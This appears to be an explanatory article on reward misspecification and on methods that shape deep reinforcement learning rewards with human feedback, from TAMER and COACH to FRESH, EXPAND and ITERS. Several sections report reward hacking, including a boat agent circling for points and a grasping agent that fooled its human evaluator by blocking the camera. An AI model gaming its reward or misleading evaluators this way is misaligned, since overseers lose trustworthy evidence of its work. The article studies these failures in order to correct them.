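# Shaping Deep Reinforcement Learning Rewards with Human-Marked Trajectories and Explanations

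## Why a reward function can be wrong and how training depends on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and a person has to write the function that computes it. If the function is wrong, the agent still gets better at collecting reward, and it becomes skilled at behaviour nobody asked for. People who could not write the correct function can often still recognise such behaviour. Good driving is hard to put into a formula, for example, but anyone can see that a car is going much too fast. In one group of methods that builds on this ability, a person looks at stretches of the agent's behaviour, marks the unwanted ones and says what is wrong with them, and software uses the marks and reasons to change the reward. *Iterative Reward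 Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposed the central example, ITERS.

### States, actions and returns

In the simplest task on which Gajcin and colleagues tested their method, an agent on a 5×5 grid has to reach a goal cell. Its *state* consists of its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates and the direction it faces. It has two *actions*, a step forward and a 90-degree clockwise turn. An *episode* ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of one is a *segment*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward function gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for each turn.

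Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the goal lies three cells straight ahead and that γ is 0.9. An agent that walks there receives −1, then −1, then 0, because the last step costs 1 and earns 1. Its return is −1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.9. An agent that turns on the spot gets 0. So the best policy under this reward is to spin, and that is what the trained agent did: it never stepped forward.

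### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning finds such a policy by estimating a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the return that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that works this way is a *value-based learner*. After each action it has seen a reward r and a next state s', and it moves its estimate a little towards a better one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the standard rule:

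Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state s', and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. The *update target*, r + γ max Q(s', a'), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

In the grid task, suppose every Q starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent tries a step forward. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so the estimate for "forward" drops to −0.5. The agent then tries a turn. The target is 0, so the estimate for "turn" stays at 0. From then on, the agent turns whenever it chooses the action with the higher value. Such learners usually also take a random action with a small probability ε to keep exploring, but exploration does not help here. Each further step forward from that cell moves the estimate for "forward" closer to −1, because turning gives a reward of 0 in the next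 cell too.

A table of values works for a 5×5 grid but not for a video game, where nearly every screen is a new state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84×84 pixels, and outputs one value per action. The agent takes the action with the highest value or, with probability ε, a random action. It then stores the transition (s, a, r, s') in a *replay buffer* that holds the last million frames. At each step the algorithm draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes the target r + γ max Q(s', a') for each, or just r if the episode ended there. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate.

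Drawing experiences from the replay buffer at random matters because consecutive frames are nearly alike, and training on them in order can cause feedback loops. The buffer also lets the algorithm use each experience many times. When the developers switched replay off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. Mnih and colleagues used the same network and settings for all seven games they tried, and their algorithm beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

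In the target, only r can reflect what a person wants. The environment supplies s', the developer fixes γ, and max Q(s', a') is the network's own estimate. Any preference that r omits therefore doesn't affect the target. For example, to keep one learning rate for all games, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and they noted that their agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. The buffer stores r as a plain number, so editing the reward function later doesn't change old transitions unless somebody recomputes their rewards.

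### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

A written reward can differ from the one a person has in mind and still do no harm. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no ranking of policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore define the fault by its effect on the best policy. Let J be the expected return counted in the *true reward*, the one that expresses what the person wants. The written reward, or *proxy reward*, is *misspecified* if

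J(best policy for the written reward) < J(best policy for the true reward).

The written reward in the grid task omits a penalty for turns. If the true reward is −1 for a turn as well as for a step, spinning through a long episode earns close to −10, while walking to the goal still earns −1.9. The written reward wrongly ranks spinning above walking to the goal.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent exploits such a gap. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives players points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The developers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other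 boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The definition refers to the *best* policy for the written reward, which a weak learner may never find, so a misspecified reward can look fine for a long time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the model's size or how fine-grained its actions were. More capable agents typically got more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. Better algorithms therefore make the problem worse, at least when the reward stays the same.

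Developers usually repair a reward function by hand: they train an agent, watch what it does, edit the function to remove the unwanted incentive and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this eventually produces usable rewards, but slowly, unsystematically and only for people who know reinforcement learning well. Each edit can also introduce a new fault. For example, a developer who sees the agent spin might set the penalty for a turn at 20, to be safe. Suppose the agent faces a wall, with the goal to its right, and a step into the wall leaves it in place with the usual penalty of 1. Pushing against the wall forever gives a total penalty of 10, which is less than the penalty for a single turn, so the retrained agent would never turn. ITERS automates this loop, using a person's marks instead of the developer's edits.

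### Reward shaping and the potential-based theorem

ITERS makes the change with *reward shaping*, an older technique originally used for another purpose, to speed up learning. Shaping adds an extra term F to the environment's reward R during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the agent trains on R + F but its designers judge it on R alone. In many navigation tasks, the only reward comes at the goal, which an untrained agent seldom reaches, so a bonus for getting closer gives it something to learn from earlier.

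An agent can learn to pursue such a bonus instead of the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that rewarded every step toward the goal and did not penalise steps away from it. An agent can collect this bonus by moving back and forth between two cells. They calculate that this loop earns about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order as the return for reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, similarly explain that the points for targets in the boat race acted as a shaping reward and changed the best policy from racing to circling.

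Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of F that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Then set

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

They proved that adding this F does not change which policies are best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can make a worse policy come out best.

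The proof of the main claim is short. Add up the discounted shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In an endless episode the first term shrinks to zero and the total is the same. Every policy therefore gets the same bonus, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

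The grid task makes this concrete. Let Φ be minus the number of cells to the goal, so that the start has potential −3. The three steps to the goal earn shaping terms of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which after discounting add up to 3. Each turn on the spot earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, and an endless series of turns, discounted, also adds up to 3. Or let Φ be 10 everywhere except at the goal. Each turn now gets −1, which looks like the missing penalty. But each step short of the goal gets −1 as well and the step into the goal gets −10, so that both policies lose exactly 10. The returns for an episode without a step limit are these:

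| Training reward | Walk to the goal | Turn for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward R | −1.9 | 0 |
| R plus shaping, Φ = minus the distance | 1.1 | 3 |
| R plus shaping, Φ = 10 outside the goal | −11.9 | −10 |
| R minus 1 for every turn | −1.9 | −10 |

In the first three rows spinning wins by the same 1.9. Only the last added term, which no potential can produce, puts walking ahead.

Wiewiora showed that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start higher by the potential, Φ. The potential therefore acts only as an initial estimate, which the learner revises with experience. The proof applies to Q-values stored in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against applying it to neural networks without qualification.

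The theorem also does not guarantee faster or safer learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava in it. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear gain and led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero, and a step into it from halfway along the route gave a shaping reward of about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over whole episodes, as the theorem requires, but an agent early in training also responds to the rewards for single steps.

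### Speeding up learning and correcting a reward

The guarantee is useful only if the best policy under R is the one the person wants. *medR* (2026), a paper on rewards for clinical decision-making, states this assumption explicitly. Its base reward is patient mortality, and preserving the best policy makes sense only if mortality already defines ideal treatment. Someone who marks the spinning agent's behaviour as unwanted rejects the assumption, so a shaping term that preserves the best policy is useless to them, however much it speeds up training.

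Shaping meant to speed up learning needs an F that keeps the best policy the same, but shaping meant to correct a wrong reward needs an F that changes it. According to Gajcin and colleagues, earlier work with human feedback assumed that the feedback agreed with the environment's reward, and they designed ITERS for cases where the two conflict.

The theorem's protection does not apply when the added term F is meant to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who learn such a correction from comparisons, point out that any true reward can be written as the proxy plus a correction, so a suitable F always exists. But no theorem identifies it, and any evidence for a particular F has to come from the person. A penalty on the wrong feature, or one of the wrong size, can change the best policy as easily as the right penalty can.

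### Learning the reward from comparisons

One can also do without a written reward altogether. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each step so that the sums over the clips would predict the answers, and the agent trained on that learned reward. The link between sums and answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If R̂(A) is the sum of predicted rewards over segment A, then

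P(person prefers A to B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

Equal sums give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Their raters needed three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, which was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks without access to the true reward.

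A learned reward can also be misspecified. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task from the same work in which the agent learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. A comparison also gives little information, because it records only that one clip was better. The rater may know that the problem was the speed or the third lane change, but has no way to enter it.

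## Human judgments of single actions as a training signal, 2008 to 2020

Researchers had people watch an agent and approve or disapprove of its individual actions nine years before Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that judging how well a task is done takes less thought than doing it. They also pointed out that a trainer often knows that the agent did badly without knowing why.

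### TAMER

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent receives no reward from the environment. Instead it learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. Learning Ĥ is an ordinary supervised learning problem: each action the trainer judged is an example, and the feedback h is its label. In the first version Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, and each piece of feedback changed every weight w by the rule

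w ← w + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)] × (the feature that w multiplies).

This resembles the Q-learning update, but the target is h alone, without the value of the next state. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights don't change, because a silent trainer may be content or may have stopped watching.

Knox and Stone deliberately had the agent ignore future feedback, assuming that the trainer had already weighed an action's long-term consequences. They later tested the alternative, in which the agent adds up predicted feedback over time as if it were ordinary reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they used models of 19 trainers' feedback in Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents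 that Knox and Stone inspected were moving in loops.

The cause appears to be that trainers give more positive than negative feedback, as 45 of 46 did in total in two earlier experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns an average of 0.5 per step by looping gets a discounted return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which can exceed anything it gains by finishing. The bonus for steps toward a goal had the same fault, since an agent could keep collecting it by moving between two cells. However, the 19 trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate feedback, and they may have adapted to that.

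Knox and Stone first tried TAMER on Tetris, where an action was the final placement of a piece. Nine people trained agents, four of whom had no background in computer science. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while the fastest comparable learner without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50. The agents improved little after that, and most trainers gave up by the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent any more. The best methods without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

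### Crediting delayed feedback

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so it is clear which placement the trainer means. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, divided the feedback among recent actions according to probability. They assumed that the trainer means a single action and chose a probability density f for the delay. An action's share of the credit is then the probability that the delay falls within the time the action lasted:

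credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the action's end to its start, in seconds before the feedback.

For Mountain Car, they assumed the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, since people can hardly react in less than 0.2 seconds. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action, which began 0.15 seconds ago, gets no credit. The previous action ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, so it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second range and gets 0.25 of the credit. The two actions before that get 0.375 each.

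The right density depends on the task, as Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, found with the Atari game Bowling. Their agent chose among four actions about 20 times a second, and they replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network that took in the last two screen images. For each piece of feedback, training reduced the error

credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

for every recent action separately. They spread the credit evenly over actions from roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds old. When they tried a density that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds, the agents learned less well. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The earlier density gives actions that old about 1 percent of the credit at most, while the even spread gives them about half.

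Fifteen minutes of training produced only about 1,000 pieces of feedback, which is few for a neural network. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the image-processing layers in advance on screens from random play, and stored all feedback in a buffer for reuse, much as DQN reuses transitions. Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. On average the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes, and by the end they had also passed a professional game tester's score. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER failed with the same screen images, and so did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, even with 50 to 100 million steps of training. Bowling was the only game tested, and it suits the method because a spectator can easily see whether a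 throw was good.

### COACH and the learner's current policy

TAMER's Ĥ has one value for each state and action. Knox and Stone suspected that this was too simple, since trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

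The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, a second saw an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings for its first step, which was the same for everyone. The group that had seen the bad dog gave this step +9.8 on average, the "alright" group −18.3 and the "good" group −10.8. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So people rewarded or punished the same action depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

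MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is best read as an *advantage*, the gain of an action over the average of the current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return if it follows that policy from s onward. If the route through the green cells is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8, the detour has an advantage of +3 for the bad dog and −3 for the good dog, which matches the signs of the ratings. The "alright" dog always takes the detour, so its advantage is 0, yet the people who rated that dog gave the lowest ratings of all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but much weaker evidence that feedback follows this formula.

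A further argument for the formula is that it fits useful ways of teaching. An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so trainers can stop praising what the agent has already learned. They can also praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this reading, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), applies feedback f directly to the parameters θ of a policy π, which gives each action a probability:

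θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s).

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the feedback f equals the action's advantage on average, these updates converge to a policy that no small change can improve. A DQN has no action probabilities to adjust. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) later treated feedback as advice that applies regardless of the current policy.

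COACH handles delayed feedback more simply than TAMER does. It assigns feedback to the action a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. On a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the fixed delay was six steps, or 0.2 seconds. The trainer could give +1, −1 or +4. With a +4, an action from nearly four minutes earlier still received half the full weight, so a +4 in effect rewarded everything the robot had done in a session.

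With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and kept forgetting. In one case, the trainer taught it to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large number. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, TAMER lowered its prediction for that action because the new label was smaller than the old one, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. However, the only trainer in this comparison was one of the researchers, who knew which teaching strategies COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks, which learned in Minecraft from raw pixels.

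### Adding feedback to the environment's reward

TAMER and COACH learn only from the trainer's feedback. The simplest way to use the environment's reward as well is to add the feedback to it and train a DQN on the sum. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a small maze, with a simulated user who approved whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. Immediate feedback sped up learning, but the gain disappeared when feedback arrived up to two steps late, because the algorithm credited it to the wrong actions.

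Arakawa and colleagues instead trained two networks separately, a DQN on the environment's reward and a Deep TAMER network on the feedback, and combined them only when the agent chose an action. It took the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

Both weights started at 1, and α_h shrank by 0.01 percent at every step, halving about every 7,000 steps. This agent, DQN-TAMER, coped best with late and infrequent feedback. It also kept improving when the feedback stopped after 30 rounds, whereas Deep TAMER stagnated. These results come from simulated users in two small grid tasks. The researchers also let a person train a toy car through facial expressions, which their software misread about 15 percent of the time. They report that the car still learned its maze, but they give no scores.

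Because the weight α_h goes to zero, the person's influence is temporary. In the grid task where the written reward makes spinning the best policy, a trainer could get a DQN-TAMER agent to walk to the goal, but the agent would probably return to spinning as α_h shrank.

### FRESH

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) returned to using human feedback in the reward, and removed the problem of delay by having people label recorded trajectories. The method, Feedback-based Reward Shaping, plays back trajectories from the DQN's replay buffer, more slowly than the game if necessary. At each step, the person can label the action and the state separately as good or bad, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of the trajectory. Each label applies to the step on the screen, so the software does not have to guess which action the person meant.

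A feedback network extends these labels to states that nobody has judged. For each state, it assigns every action a probability f(a) of being the best one, with the probabilities summing to 1. A "good" label for action a adds −log f(a) to the error that training reduces, and a "bad" label adds −log (1 − f(a)). In Bowling, with four actions and no prior knowledge, each f(a) is 0.25, so a "good" label produces an error of 1.39 and a "bad" one only 0.29. A "bad" label rules out one action but doesn't show which of the other three is best. "Bad" labels outnumbered "good" ones by about five to one.

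The network has ten output branches for actions and ten for states, which share their lower layers but learn from different random samples of the labels. FRESH averages their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a lack of confidence. For actions, it measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the action numbers that the branches pick. An even split between actions 1 and 2 therefore passes the threshold that worked best, while an even split between actions 1 and 4 fails, although the branches are equally divided in both cases.

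The agent then trains on

r = r_e + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s,

where r_e is the environment's reward. The term r_a is 1 if the agent takes the action the network considers best, and r_s is 1 if the next state counts as good, in both cases only when the network is confident enough. Otherwise they are 0. Disapproval therefore never produces a penalty, only a missing bonus.

Xiao and colleagues cap the environment's rewards at 1, as in the original DQN, so four steps that earn both bonuses are worth more than any single reward from the game. Early in training, the agent could get stuck repeating the same behavior to collect the bonuses. To counter this, the researchers penalized the agent whenever two successive screens were nearly identical, and suggested potential-based shaping as a more principled remedy for future work.

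The FRESH experiments used Bowling and Skiing because both games give rewards late. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only after the next turn, and in Skiing, the reward for passing through gates comes at the end of the run. A person first gave 500 labels for Bowling or 5,000 for Skiing on trajectories from random play, then more after every 30 games. Over five training runs with different feedback, FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4 percent more than a human expert. An improved version of DQN had scored 70.5 without feedback. In Skiing, FRESH averaged −4,400, the same as the expert.

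Deep TAMER had already reached about 180 in Bowling without using the game's score, so most of the lead over the expert probably came from the human feedback. Further runs in Bowling support this. Labels on actions alone did almost as well as both kinds together, while labels on states alone were not enough. The average fell below the expert's when each kind of label had one branch instead of ten.

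Agents that learn only from the game score have since beaten these results. *Agent57* (2020) reports −4,203 in Skiing, and the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reached about 262 of Bowling's 270 points and −3,273 in Skiing. The score was the right reward in both games, but DQN was poor at learning from it.

### What the person has to know

All these methods assume that the person can tell which action is right in a given state. Xiao and colleagues make this explicit by assuming that each state has exactly one best action. None of the methods was tested where the person's judgments conflicted with the environment's reward. The trainers in Mountain Car had instructions to maximise the task's reward, even though the agent never saw it. Xiao and colleagues treat the environment's reward as accurate and attribute wrong bonuses to human error.

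FRESH would have difficulty correcting a faulty reward. Suppose a person trains the spinning agent with it and approves of every step towards the goal, three cells away. With both bonuses, the three steps earn −0.7, −0.7 and +0.3, a discounted return of about −1.1. Spinning still earns 0, so it remains the better policy. TAMER and COACH avoid this conflict by not using the environment's reward, but the person has to teach the whole task.

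The assumption that people can judge single actions fails in tasks such as driving. Gajcin and colleagues point out that a small change of speed is hard to evaluate on its own.

Suppose a car travels at 110 km/h and each second either holds its speed or adds 2 km/h. After 20 increases it is travelling at 150 km/h. No single increase looks wrong, and a passenger could barely tell 130 km/h from 132. If the passenger objects at 150, Deep TAMER applies the objection only to the last few increases, because its window is four seconds long. If the passenger objects to every increase from the start, the car learns never to speed up.

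A careful trainer could still solve this case by objecting only above a certain speed, since speed is part of the state, but that does not work for a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down. Accelerating at 110 km/h is fine when the car is overtaking but annoying when it is the tenth change of speed in a minute. Unless the state includes a record of recent speeds, both cases have the same state and action, so Ĥ(s, a) must give them the same value. To object to the tenth change but not the first, the passenger has to be able to mark the whole minute.

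## Adding explanations to feedback in deep Q-learning, 2020 and 2021

None of the methods from TAMER to FRESH lets the trainer give a reason for a label. An 84×84 image has 7,056 pixels, and a network needs many labels to learn which few mattered to the trainer. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) introduced EXPAND in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It lets the trainer add a simple kind of reason by drawing boxes around the parts of the image that matter. EXPAND then blurs everything outside the boxes in several different ways, turning one label into several training examples. Guan and colleagues presented the final version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

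*Augmentation* means making artificial examples from a real one, and supervised learning already had a version that used explanations. In CAIPI, from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), a classifier shows the user its prediction and the parts of the input that led to it, such as words in a document. The user corrects the label if necessary and points out any words that should not count. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that the software then replaces the irrelevant parts with random values, a fixed substitute or values from other examples, and keeps the correct label. For example, a classifier might file a message about space travel under "religion" because of the sender's name. Copies of the message with other senders, all labelled "space", train it to ignore the name. In EXPAND, by contrast,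 the trainer marks the relevant parts with boxes, without seeing what the agent relied on, and everything outside the boxes counts as irrelevant.

### How a label changes the Q-values

An EXPAND agent is a DQN that learns from the environment's reward as usual. After every fourth episode, the software plays back a recent trajectory, and the trainer can label actions as good or bad and draw boxes on the screen. The labels go into a separate buffer, and each training update draws 64 of them along with 64 ordinary transitions.

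DQN-TAMER kept feedback in a separate network. EXPAND applies it directly to the Q-values, through the advantage. Since a DQN prefers the action with the highest Q-value, V(s), the value of its current policy, is simply that maximum:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a').

The advantage is 0 for the agent's preferred action and negative for every other. A "good" label means that the advantage should be 0, and a "bad" label that it should be negative. Unlike in COACH, a trainer can't praise a mediocre action for being an improvement, because "good" always means "best". The *advantage loss* measures how far the Q-values are from the trainer's judgment:

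- "good": max Q(s, a') − Q(s, a)
- "bad": Q(s, a) − [highest Q of any other action − m] if a is the preferred action, and 0 otherwise

The margin m is 0.05. Take a moment in Pong, a simple game of table tennis, with these Q-values:

| Action | Q-value | Advantage | Loss if labelled "good" | Loss if labelled "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Stay | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
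| Down | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the trainer approves of "down", the loss is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and training reduces it by raising the value of "down", lowering that of "up", or both. If the trainer disapproves of "up", the loss is 0.50 − (0.47 − 0.05) = 0.08. Disapproval of "stay" or "down" changes nothing because another action already has a higher value.

Guan and colleagues write that a "bad" action's Q-value should be at least the margin m below that of the best alternative, but the formula they print doesn't achieve this. While "up" is the preferred action, m adds a constant 0.05 to the loss, so it doesn't affect the direction or size of the update. Once "up" falls to 0.46, just below "stay", the loss is 0 and the correction stops.

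### How the boxes multiply a label

Let M be 1 for pixels inside a box and 0 for pixels outside, and let G(x) be a blurred copy of the image x. The augmented image is

φ(x) = M × x + (1 − M) × G(x).

The image is unchanged inside the boxes and blurred outside them. The printed formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the inside of the boxes, but the text clearly describes blurring the irrelevant regions. The 2020 preprint uses the same formula for both kinds of image and inverts the mask when blurring the irrelevant regions, so the final version probably omits the inversion by mistake.

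EXPAND makes five copies of each labelled state, which differ in the strength of the blur and the size of the neighbourhood it averages over, either 5×5 or 11×11 pixels. Training then imposes two requirements on the copies.

One is that the trainer's judgment still holds, so the advantage loss applies to every copy and to the original. Suppose the trainer approved of "up" in the Pong example, and that in one blurred copy the network gives 0.44 for "up", 0.47 for "stay" and 0.31 for "down". The loss is 0 on the original but 0.03 on the copy, because a change outside the boxes made the agent prefer "stay".

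The Q-values must also stay the same in each copy. An *invariance loss* penalises the distance between Q(s, a) and Q(φ(s), a) for each action and each copy. In the example, the differences are 0.06, 0 and 0.01. This loss penalises changes that the advantage loss does not. If a copy's values were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.10, "up" would still be the best action and the advantage loss would be 0, even though every value would have dropped by 0.20 without any relevant change in the state.

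A network could also satisfy the second requirement by giving every action the same value in every state, which would make it useless. Guan and colleagues therefore weight the invariance loss at only 0.1 and the advantage loss at 1.0, and add both to the ordinary DQN loss.

Blurring is a compromise. Guan and colleagues write that changing whole objects would be ideal, for example by moving the other passengers in a taxi game, but this is difficult even in a simulator. A blurred passenger is still in the same place, so the copies teach the network to ignore the passenger's sharp outline but not to ignore the passenger entirely.

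### Feedback that leaves the reward unchanged

EXPAND changes the losses that train the Q-function and leaves the reward function unchanged. The labels stay in their buffer, so their influence doesn't fade on a schedule, as it does in DQN-TAMER. But the DQN loss keeps moving the Q-values towards targets computed from the written reward.

A simplified calculation for the grid task in which the written reward favours spinning shows how the two interact. The update target is −1 for a step forward and 0 for a turn. Suppose that these targets stay fixed, that the trainer labels the step "good", and that training samples the label as often as it samples each transition. The total loss is then

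(Q_forward + 1)² + (Q_turn)² + (Q_turn − Q_forward)

for as long as turning is ahead. It is smallest when both values are −0.5, which is a tie. With a cost of 3 per step instead of 1, turning would stay ahead by 2. A squared loss pulls harder the further an estimate is from its target, whereas the pull of the label is constant. Sampling the label more often could close the larger gap too, but again only as far as a tie, because the loss for a "good" label ends there.

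Even if the labels got this agent to the goal, the reward function would still be wrong, and the next agent trained on it alone would spin again. To motivate their work, Guan and colleagues describe a passenger who wants a robot taxi to slow down while he drinks his coffee, a preference that a written reward is unlikely to include. They didn't test such a case. In their experiments, the feedback and the reward pointed to the same goal, and they measured how quickly the agent learned to reach it.

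### Tests with simulated feedback

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on five tasks, with five training runs for each. One was Pixel-Taxi, a small grid shown as an image, where the agent must pick the right passenger out of several and take them to a destination. The passengers' positions change every episode, and the agent is rewarded only for dropping off the right one. The other four tasks were Atari games: Pong, Asterix, Enduro (a racing game, limited to 1,000 steps), and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

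All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users. Agents already trained on the task provided the judgments for Pixel-Taxi and Pong, and a hand-written program drew the boxes in every task. The program highlighted the taxi, the right passenger and the destination in Pixel-Taxi, and the lanes, the player's car and the cars ahead in Enduro.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND needed about 35 percent fewer environment steps and labels than learning from labels alone. The saving in labels follows from the saving in steps, because the simulated user judged one episode in four, so an agent that learned in fewer steps also needed fewer labels. An earlier version of the paper gives about 130,000 steps and 30,000 labels for Pixel-Taxi, and 140,000 steps and 35,000 labels for Pong, close to one label for every four steps in both.

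In Enduro, EXPAND took 80,000 steps, compared with 120,000 without explanations. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than an agent that received the same labels without boxes. The player gets no reward there until they cross the room to fetch a key, and a DQN that explores at random hardly ever gets that far. Labels help by showing which way to go, and boxes probably add little.

### Whether the boxes or the blurring made the difference

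Guan and colleagues blurred whole frames to test whether blurring helps a network generalise even without a trainer's boxes. This did not perform as well as EXPAND. The ball in Pong is only a pixel or two wide at this resolution, so blurring the whole frame smears the object the label depends on. The location of the blur mattered much more than the number of blurred copies, since going from one copy to five or twelve brought only slight gains.

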